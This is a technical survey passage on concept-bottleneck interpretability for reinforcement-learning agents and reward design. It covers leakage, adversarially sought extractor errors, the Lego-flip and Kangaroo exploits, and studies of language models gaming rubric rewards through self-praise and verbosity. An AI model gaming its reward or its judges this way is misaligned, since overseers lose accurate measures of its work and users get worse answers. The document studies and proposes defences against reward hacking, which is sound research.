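The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy matters. With the usual logarithmic loss, reporting 0.85 instead of 0.95 for an open door raises the concept loss by −ln 0.85 + ln 0.95, or about 0.11. This happens on half the days, so the average increase is 0.056, while the better routes gain 0.5 a day. If we count lost reward as the task loss, the code lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 9. Raising λ further makes the code's changes to the reported values smaller but doesn't remove the code, because the extractor could report 0.94 instead of 0.95, which adds about a tenth as much loss and still reveals the vase.

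This undermines the main argument for confinement, that a policy cannot act on information it never receives. Designers might remove the cue for an exploit from the feature list, but joint training could encode it in the decimals of another feature. A flawed reward would encourage this, because the policy would earn more reward by using the cue.

An extractor trained only on labels can still leak information if the policy reads its unrounded output, because a vase in the image may happen to lower the extractor's confidence about the door. Raman and colleagues trained their extractors separately from the policy but kept the outputs unrounded to preserve information, so leakage may account for some of the reward their agents earned with learned concepts. SCoBots avoid the problem in their Atari tests because the positions come from the game's memory and the relations from fixed formulas.

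### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Accuracy does not reveal leakage, as the door example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing how much the reported concept reveals about the right answer with how much the true concept does:

leakage = [I(reported concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer), or 0 if this is negative.

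Here I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and H is the number of bits needed to specify the answer. In the example, the true state of the door gives 0 bits about the answer, which is the better route. The reported value gives 1 bit and H is 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much more information the reported concepts contain about one another than the true concepts do.

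A simpler test is to replace every reported concept with its true value and see whether the answers get worse. Parisini and colleagues compared two classifiers of simple 3D shapes that both got 100% of concepts and answers right. One lost no accuracy when they inserted the true concepts. The other, trained with a λ ten times smaller, fell 67 percentage points below a model trained on the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the first leakage score's correlation with such losses ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A drop in accuracy reliably indicates leakage, but leakage can also occur without one.

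*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) adds a variation that needs no true labels and overwrites the concepts with the model's own rounded answers. Every yes or no stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the discarded decimals. The models tested sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. When an image-recognition model labelled the concepts, correcting every concept cut a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. Overwriting concepts with the models' own answers caused a similar drop. The same problem arose when a language model chose the concepts, with accuracy falling from 72.7% to 64.1%, which matters for designers who want a language model to write the feature list.

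Other tests check for information where there should be none. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures how well a model can still answer using the concepts least related to the task. Its example is a model that classifies people as male by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another score based on information, and finds that the score's stability depends on the program used to estimate it.

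The most reliable way to reduce leakage is to train the extractor only on concept labels, train the next stage on true concepts, and round every value to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models built this way. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to make a representation hold only the information it should. Rounding alone is not enough if the two stages are still trained together, because the extractor could still learn to output the wrong value for the door on days with a vase.

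When rounding hurts performance too much, designers can look for the cause of the leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the stage after the bottleneck was too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 could interfere with learning the task. All these measurements come from classifiers, and agents may leak more or less.

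### Whether to allow an unnamed channel

Some designers deliberately let extra information through, such as the residual that some of the tag-playing robots received alongside their concepts. They hope this will keep performance high when the concepts are not enough, though it makes the agent's input somewhat harder to read.

To stop the residual from duplicating the concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues use whitening, which removes correlations between the two. They often apply it only partially because full whitening makes training unstable. Whitening does not remove information that the concepts lack, which the residual is meant to carry. How much the residual reduces readability is still conjecture. Their robots without a residual received five kinds of concept and those with one received three, so comparing them does not isolate the residual's effect.

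*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes the best case for such channels. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts can be too inaccurate to be useful. On a task with 200 bird species and only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts about equally well.

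People could also still correct the second model, provided its training included an extra loss term. This term penalises wrong answers the model gives when all the concepts are set to their true values, which teaches the model to use the named concepts and reserve the unnamed numbers for the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs that mattered most for each species with those in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same with the extra term and 2.0 without it.

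This argument is good for a bird classifier but weaker for a confined agent whose designers deliberately removed a cue, because 500 unnamed numbers could easily carry it. Shortcuts are a central concern for confinement. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn them but sets the issue aside because they affect neural networks in general.

An unnamed channel may also fail when conditions change. In one test by Skirzyński and colleagues, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that never appeared in training and that no concept on the list described. They tried three designs that let extra information bypass the concepts. Even with every concept corrected, none scored above the 88% that an ordinary network reached. In one design, a separate program could recover the missing foot shape from the extra information with 99% accuracy, but the model had not learned to use it for unfamiliar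 feet.

Designers who want better performance and can tolerate hidden inputs could therefore add a residual with the extra loss term. Those who rely on the agent lacking certain information should leave out the residual, as Delfosse and colleagues do, and either accept lower performance or add a named concept.

### Errors that an agent can seek out

Even without leakage, an extractor sometimes reports the wrong value. Small error rates add up when a decision depends on many concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. When they lowered the image resolution, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

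The location of the errors also matters. In the task with fictional robots, a simulated expert and a language model each gave correct values for about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, but the language model's achieved only 11% because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting.

Raman and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.1 that if no concept is perfect, however accurate the concepts are, an adversary who chooses the states in which each one is wrong can raise the abstraction error to its maximum. That maximum is the largest difference in action value between any two states. The proof takes the two states whose action values differ most and, in one of them, flips every concept on which they disagree. The two states now have identical features, so the agent has to treat them alike. In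 a world with a million states, this requires misreading only one state, so every concept can still be 99.9999% accurate.

Random errors are much less dangerous. If a concept's true value differs between two states, and it is reported correctly with probability δ in each state, independently, then the reported values also differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is 90.5% for δ = 0.95. With three such concepts, the chance that at least one separates the states is 99.9%. Extra concepts therefore protect against independent errors, but not against an adversary or a single cause, such as glare, that affects them all.

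The lemma describes a worst case. An agent that almost never reaches the misread state loses almost nothing. But an agent's actions affect which states it reaches, and training can make a rare state common. Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor earns a reward of 1 whenever its extractor reports a delivery, and it can make one real delivery every four steps. In one state out of 10,000, with the camera pressed against a shiny door, the extractor reports a delivery that has not happened. If the robot learns to stay in this state, it earns 1 at every step, four times as much as it would by making deliveries. The extractor is still 99.99% accurate across all states, but it is now wrong at nearly every step.

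This incentive exists because the reward depends on the extractor. If the reward comes from an independent source, such as the game's own score, misread states usually lower the agent's reward, so training steers it away from them. That is a good reason to measure the reward separately from the features the policy uses. The noise test of SCoBots is limited evidence about this incentive, because its random errors gave the agents no particular state to seek out.

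Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to reduce labelling, but it also offers a partial defence. Each round collects new labels in states that the latest policy visits, so an exploit that appears in one round may be labelled in the next. In the more complex tasks, the final round also penalises a new policy for straying from the previous one, which keeps it near states the extractor was trained on. After that round, nobody checks which states the policy visits. LICORICE also gives labelling priority to states on which the copies of the extractor disagree, so it may miss an error that all of them share.

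## Writing rewards in terms of the features

Designers can also write an agent's reward in terms of its features. They can then quickly correct a reward that leads to unwanted behaviour, and anyone can read the terms they add. But a readable term may still reward the wrong thing, and a reward made only of listed features gives the agent no reason to protect anything else.

### Extra rewards in Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing

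SCoBots, the Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues, can receive an expert reward on top of the game's own. It is a weighted sum of concepts:

expert reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ

Each g is the current value of a concept, such as a distance or a speed, and each α is a weight that a person chooses. Even a small weight can produce a penalty larger than the game's own reward. With a weight of −0.01 on the vertical distance between paddle and ball, a Pong agent that stays 20 pixels away for 60 steps gets a total penalty of 12, while the rally is worth only one point.

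In Pong, this kind of term helps because the game's own reward is rare. An agent playing at random needed 2,230 steps on average to get one. With an extra reward for staying level with the ball, an untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. The trained agent also did not rely on the opponent's paddle, a shortcut that other Pong agents had learned.

Kangaroo has a different problem, because its reward favours the wrong behaviour. A mother kangaroo must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys earns more than climbing, so agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward, which they describe as based on the distance to the joey. The guided agents then completed the level every time, which neither the pixel agents nor the unguided SCoBots managed.

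In the code, the kangaroo earns this reward for moving right on the lowest floor, left on the floor above, and so on to the top, with a fifth as much per pixel for moving upwards. A reward based only on distance to the joey could have penalised the kangaroo for walking away from the joey to reach a ladder, so the designers had to know the route and write it into the reward.

In Skiing, an agent loses a few points at each step for the time taken, but is rewarded for the number of gates passed only at the end, so it can hardly tell which turns earned that reward. Delfosse and colleagues added one reward term for progress towards the next two flags and another for speed. The average score rose from below that of random play (−17,098) to 83% of the way from the random score to the human score (−4,336). They describe this as reaching human scores, though results varied widely between runs.

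These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the added rewards, because the guided agents also had shorter feature lists and, in Kangaroo, fewer actions. The new reward probably made the main difference in Kangaroo, since the guided agents could still punch.

### Rewarding progress or position

The speed term in Skiing fixed a problem with the first version of the expert reward, which used only the horizontal distances to the two flags. With that version, the skier learned to stop between them. A reward for being in a good position is given at every step, so an agent may gain more by staying there than by moving on. Suppose a skier earns 1 for each step spent between the flags, with γ = 0.99. Passing through in five steps gives a discounted return of about 4.9, while stopping there forever gives 100.

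Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, warn that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential Φ is a number for each state that measures how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, a potential-based reward pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 1 between the flags and 0 elsewhere. Entering the gate then adds 0.99 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.01, and leaving subtracts 1. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero whether the skier leaves at once, later or never. The skier gets an early hint that gates matter but cannot gain reward overall by stopping in one.

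Because a potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, it can speed up learning in Pong or Skiing but cannot correct a game that gives more points for punching monkeys than for climbing. The Kangaroo reward resembles a potential-based one because walking back cancels the reward for walking forward. However, it does not penalize staying on a higher floor, so an agent that climbs keeps the reward it gained. Designers who want to change the agent's goal need a term like this, and they have to check for themselves that the new goal is right.

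### The Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one, so they also rewarded the earlier stages.

| Stage | Test | Reward per step |
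|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The full version also included rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. With all of these rewards, the arm learned the whole task.

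The grasp test counts a brick 3 cm above the table as held by the gripper. Popov and colleagues wrote that this height was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While they were designing the rewards, however, one agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, which they attributed to measuring from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The popular account by Krakovna and colleagues describes the reward as the height of that face, but the published reward is a fixed amount given when the brick is above a threshold height.

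The readable feature didn't help because the mistake was inferring from the brick's height that the arm was holding it. Anyone could understand a height in centimetres, and the simulator measured it correctly, but people could not check that inference by reading the number. Giving the policy fewer features would probably not have helped either, because an arm can learn a flipping movement without an input for which way up the brick is. The reward needed more information, and the agent's inputs already included the orientation of both bricks, but the grasp test did not use it.

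Designers could have found this flaw before training by testing the inference directly. They could place the brick on the table in many orientations, with the arm away from it, and compute the grasping reward each time. Any reward above zero would be a mistake, and an upside-down brick would be one of the first cases tested. The same method works for other reward terms if designers can write down what each term should imply and then search for states where it gives a reward but the implication is false. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification of the finished stack, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face, and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

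A search like this would not have found another failure in the same project. Some agents picked up the brick but never stacked it, because they stopped receiving the grasping reward before they received the stacking reward, and agents that had never stacked a brick had only experienced the loss. Stacking would still have earned more. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25, while spending ten steps without reward and then having a finished stack for 90 steps earns 90.

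Popov and colleagues also avoided most of these extra rewards by starting each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller. The arm therefore often began close to a finished stack, and it learned the task from the stacking reward alone within a million steps. This method needs a demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task, but it leaves far fewer reward terms to get wrong.

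### What happens to whatever the reward omits

The grasping reward misjudged something that the designers had thought about. A reward can also leave out things that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens to these under four assumptions:

- The world consists of several attributes. More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any attribute the proxy mentions is better for the proxy.
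- The attributes compete for a shared limit, such as money or time, so more of any one uses up part of it.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy as far as it can, and the world settles into a final state.

Their Theorem 1 states that every attribute missing from the proxy then ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the world would not yet have settled.

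Suppose an agent divides ten units between two goods, a and b. Their combined true value is √a + √b, but the designers reward only a.

| a | b | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts at (1, 9), the proxy helps at first. The true value rises to 4.47 when the goods are equal, then falls to 3.16. Moving the last unit accounts for 0.84 of this loss, and moving the four units before it accounts for the other 0.47. Rewarding √a instead of a makes no difference, because the agent still gets more reward by taking everything from b.

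Here the loss is limited because b cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large, provided a missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any level the person might name. This holds, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to value and cost, and each attribute adds less value relative to its cost as it increases.

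The theorem concerns the features mentioned in the reward, regardless of which features the policy reads. An agent with no feature for b can still take every unit away from b. The assumption of a shared limit is the easiest to question. It holds in the vase example because the vase is on the short route, so protecting it takes the robot extra time. If breaking the vase saved nothing, the robot would have no incentive to break it, although it might still knock it over by accident.

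Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute missing from the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the agent has to know what those attributes are. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whichever attribute currently adds the most value per unit of resources used. At (1, 9), an extra unit of a is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of b, so the designers reward a. At (5, 5), the two are worth the same, and the designers switch the agent off.

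Updating the proxy reward guarantees improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for overseers to react and does not waste what it takes from other attributes. Overseers also need to see the attributes missing from the reward to know when to intervene. If they see only the features in the reward, they will see a rise from 5 to 10 and have no reason to stop the agent.

### Reward models built from named concepts

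Designers of chatbots cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they often train a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Such a network is usually hard to interpret. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a concept bottleneck inside it. Their model scores each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and then computes

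reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀.

Here each c is a concept score, and each weight w depends on the user's request, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a poem. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for verbosity, and the other seven are zero. Answer A scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 on these concepts, for a total of 0.68. Answer B scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.69. An ordinary reward model would have produced only the two totals, but here the designer can see that B wins only because of its verbosity score. If the designer sets the weight on verbosity to zero, A wins by 0.66 to 0.60.

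Laguna and colleagues mainly studied how to learn the concepts from fewer labels. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and had GPT-4o compare the answers on each concept. Concept accuracy improved faster when they requested the labels they expected to be most informative than when they requested labels at random. Both methods predicted preferences with about the same accuracy.

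The experiment does not show whether ten concepts are enough to describe what people want. The researchers generated the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so nothing could be missing from the list. They also did not train a chatbot on the reward, so they could not see whether it would game the reward. The model learned its concepts and preferences jointly and used unrounded scores. Both choices allow leakage, a risk the researchers warn about, which means a score labelled "correctness" could reward something else.

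### How language models game a rubric

Rubrics are a more common way to reward language models through named concepts. For each request, a rubric lists weighted criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. People can read every criterion, but several studies from 2026 show how models still learn to exploit them.

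In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three stronger models check the results. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of this credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

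Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In others, it gave credit for a claim the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. These errors are like an extractor reporting the wrong value, and a better judge makes fewer of them.

A better judge cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In the medical test with the strong judge, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics explain much of this pattern, because about 90% of their weight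 rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

This resembles the two-goods example, since making an answer more complete tends to make it less concise, and the rubric mainly rewarded completeness. But Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether adding more negative criteria would prevent the decline. Writing enough of these criteria would also be difficult, because an answer can mislead in more ways than anyone can list.

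Deliberately adding a flaw to the reward gives clearer evidence of what the flaw causes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The models learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight tests. When the bonus was for self-praise, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

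The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. This is a problem for rubric writers because such a feature also looks like a sensible criterion.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, recorded a rise and fall like that in the two-goods example. During training on medical questions, the judge's score climbed to 72%. A stronger judge's score also rose, peaked at 31.2% around step 240, and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's score rises.

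To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. They score all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. They also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped as a group.

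Late in training, randomly dropping criteria raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. The score still declined, but more slowly. In science, the largest model lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. The continued decline is unsurprising, since dropping criteria doesn't add the ones that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a complementary approach by repairing defects in the rubric before training.

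### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Designers usually correct a handwritten reward by training an agent, watching what goes wrong and editing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the editing. They keep the proxy and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction.

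1. They train an agent on the current reward.
2. A person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A neural network learns a correction that makes the reward agree with these comparisons.
4. They train the agent again and repeat the process.

If the proxy already ranks two attempts as the person does, the learning rule keeps the correction for both close to zero. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the rule tends to lower the worse attempt's reward rather than raise the better one's. This suits the common case in which a proxy gives too much reward to an exploit. The researchers weaken both tendencies over time, in case the proxy is wrong in some other way.

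Starting from a proxy can save many comparisons. Suppose an agent chooses one of 1,000 options, and the proxy overrates a single bad option but ranks the best one second. The agent picks the bad option, one comparison with the reference exposes it, and the agent then picks the best. With random pairs, it would take 500 comparisons on average for the bad option to come up.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy counts every tomato as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler, so the agent never waters them all. After two repairs, the method beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in three of the four tasks. In the traffic simulation, it tied with learning from comparisons alone. By the end, it matched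 or beat all the alternatives in every task, and its agents did better than the reference policies.

These results come from three runs per task, in which a program made the comparisons using the true reward. A person might find the comparisons much harder, since one attempt in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. Performance on that task also eventually declined when the agent trained for longer on the repaired reward.

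The researchers prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the comparisons are error-free and cover every attempt the two policies could produce. But it may not be the best behaviour available, because if the agent already beats the reference and the proxy ranks the two correctly, further comparisons between them give no reason to change the reward.

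The method also makes the reward less readable. The correction is a neural network that takes the full state as input, so a person can read the original terms but not what the network adds to them. Designers could restrict the correction to the named features, but if the list leaves out the vase, the correction would have to treat a delivery that breaks it the same as one that doesn't. They could instead train the correction on the full state and look at the moments where it subtracts the most from the reward. If a broken vase appears in most of them, they can add it to the list, write a penalty for it by hand, and check whether the correction is still needed.

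## Reading the agent's decisions and correcting them

An agent can earn reward for the wrong reason, and designers can't tell this from its score. If its features have names, designers can look at how it uses them to choose an action. When they find a mistake, they can correct a feature's value or remove the feature. The clearest example comes from Pong, where this kind of inspection exposed a previously unnoticed shortcut.

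### The shortcut in Pong

SCoBots choose actions with a decision tree over relations between objects, and they won at Pong by about 17 points on average. When Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through the tree at single moments of play, they found a problem that the score had not revealed. At one moment, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

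This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. To measure the link, the researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over its range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and predicting it from the opponent's paddle leaves a typical error of

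45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that lines up with the predicted height usually hits the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest the agent preferred the paddle as a cue because the ball flickers on the screen. That explanation fits pixel-reading agents better than SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory.

To test their suspicion, they ran the trained agents in a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both SCoBots and pixel agents fell to about the level of random play. However, the agents had never played without a visible opponent, so they might instead have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Another version helps separate the two explanations. The opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so the agent can't use its paddle as a guide when it needs one.

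The researchers then removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent. It scored about as well as before in the ordinary game and could also play the one with the invisible opponent. It won by returning steep shots that are hard for the opponent to catch, which doesn't require knowing where the opponent is.

The SCoBot with the full list of named features took the same shortcut as the pixel agents, relying on the opponent, and the list may even have made this easier by supplying the distance between the paddles directly. The names did let someone find the problem and remove its source. But that person also had to know which of two nearly identical numbers was the wrong one to follow, and the tree does not show this. A good human player watches the opponent to place the ball out of reach, so a designer could reasonably have kept the opponent on the list.

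Delfosse and colleagues mention a narrower repair that drops only the distance between the two paddles and keeps the opponent's position. This is riskier because a neural network could recompute the distance from the two positions and relearn the shortcut.

### Importance maps and decision paths

A common way to inspect a pixel agent is an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence its choice. Maps of Pong agents trained with two different methods highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden, even though the maps suggested that they tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent.

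The maps may have been accurate, since an agent that positions its paddle by the opponent's and uses the ball for a smaller adjustment does depend on all three objects. But a map shows only where the policy is sensitive, so "move to the ball's height" and "move to the opponent's height" could produce much the same map. A decision path includes the comparison the agent makes, such as whether the opponent's paddle is more than a certain distance above its own, and people can check that against what they meant the agent to do.

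Even when a policy is readable, a reviewer can easily start with the wrong part of it, because the part the agent uses most often may not matter most to its performance. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays the board game Go by assigning each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. To measure each concept's importance, the researchers replaced the agent's moves under that concept with random legal ones and played 500 games. The most common concept covered 33% of positions, and disrupting it lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Disrupting another concept, which covered only 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%.

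### From a suspicious path to a repair

The Pong case suggests a procedure that designers could use for other agents.

1. Trace the decision path at a sample of moments, including some just before the agent gains or loses a lot.
2. Compare each path with the reason a competent person would give. In Skiing, a SCoBot turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally, which is a reason a skier might accept. In Pong, the path used the wrong object.
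3. State a hypothesis that predicts something. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle, it should miss the ball when the paddle is hidden.
4. Change the environment so that the intended reason and the suspected one lead to different actions, and run the agent there.
5. Repair the part that is at fault. If a feature has the wrong value, correct the extractor. If the agent relies on a misleading feature, remove it. If the agent uses sensible features to pursue the wrong goal, as in Kangaroo, where it stayed at the bottom to punch monkeys, change the reward.
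6. Train the agent again, then repeat the test and trace new paths, in case it has found another stand-in.

Designers can sometimes do step 4 without building a new environment, by overwriting a feature and checking whether the action changes. *Prism* reports doing this in 500 positions, replacing the assigned concept with five alternatives in each. Overwriting a feature takes less work than altering a game, but it can create combinations of features that never occur in practice, and an agent's response to those is weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

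Retraining is essential after removing a feature, because an agent that has learned to rely on that feature fails without it, roughly as happened in the game with the invisible opponent. The training time was modest here. Training a SCoBot for Pong took 5 hours 42 minutes with the shortened list and 7 hours 41 minutes with the full one. Across the nine games, shortening the lists cut the average training time from about 12.5 hours to 7.5.

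Step 1 is the weakest part of the procedure because a path describes only one decision. If a shortcut affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 100 paths will miss it 37% of the time. Reading the whole tree would avoid this, but a tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 endings. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that designers can cut such trees back up to a point without losing reward. A smaller tree should be easier to check, but the paper measured size by counting endings and calls for controlled studies with people to confirm the benefit.

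### When the tree is only a copy

A decision path explains an action with certainty only if the tree chooses the action, as it does in the finished SCoBot. Other researchers fit a tree to a neural network but still use the network to choose actions, so the tree's path may not show why the network chose an action.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured how often their decision trees chose the same action as the original network. One tree for the Atari game RoadRunner did so in 54.7% of states, although it scored higher than the network. Replacing the network with that tree might be an improvement, but the tree is wrong almost half the time when used to explain the network's choices.

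Their trees have a more basic problem. A network compresses each screen into 16 unnamed numbers. One path for MsPacman tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695, and then selects action 7. A reader can follow these tests but can't tell whether the agent is fleeing a ghost or chasing fruit, which makes step 2 of the procedure impossible. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this limitation and hope that models trained on both images and text can supply features with clearer meanings.

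A follow-up paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), fits the tree to every state the agent visits in 1,000 games. The earlier method used only a small set of states on the border between two actions (36 for MsPacman), so the new tree should copy the agent more faithfully. *ReShap* also uses a language model to describe the policy in ordinary words. This is convenient, but the 16 features still have no names, and a fluent description could make them seem better understood than they are.

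### Correcting values while the agent runs

Removing a feature changes the agent permanently. A person can also correct a feature's value for a single decision, which is called a concept intervention. For example, if the extractor labels a closed door as open, the person changes the value and the policy chooses again.

Raman and colleagues tested this in four of their tasks. They stopped training the policy and the extractor early so that there would be mistakes to correct. A program standing in for a user then set a random half of the concepts to their true values. After these corrections, agents whose concepts came from Decision-Relevant Selection, the researchers' algorithm for choosing features, earned more reward than agents using any other selection method. The advantage was 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

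These percentages compare different ways of choosing concepts, all after correction, and the same algorithm was also ahead before correction. The results support choosing concepts well if people are going to correct them, but the percentages do not measure how much the corrections helped.

Raman and colleagues also prove that a list of concepts with a smaller abstraction error earns at least as much reward as one with a larger error when the same share of each list has been corrected. The proof assumes that a smaller abstraction error means more reward when all concepts are accurate, and that the better of two lists stays better as accuracy falls. These assumptions come close to stating the conclusion, and they can fail. A variant of the algorithm that chooses concepts to suit the extractor's expected errors sometimes did worse after correction, because correction removed those errors.

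The simulated user is also more capable than any real one, since it always knows the true value and responds instantly. In the version of the Atari games that SCoBots played, an agent acts once every five frames, or about 12 times a second, which is too fast for anyone to check dozens of concepts. A person could step in much more realistically in Raman and colleagues' diabetes task, where five minutes pass between decisions. But the researchers left that task out of this test because the extractor made no mistakes there.

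Correcting values would not have repaired the agent in Pong, because the tree already had the right height for the opponent's paddle and the mistake was in using it. Correcting values during play fixes only errors of perception, and only if the policy uses the concept as its name suggests. Otherwise, an accurate correction can lead to a worse action, as in the leakage example with the front door.

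### Whether readable models help people

Much of the case for readable agents rests on what people could do with them, but researchers seldom check this. Bogani, Debole and colleagues point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) that few studies have tested whether concept bottlenecks help people make decisions. The Pong case involved no outside participants, and the people who found the shortcut had built the agent.

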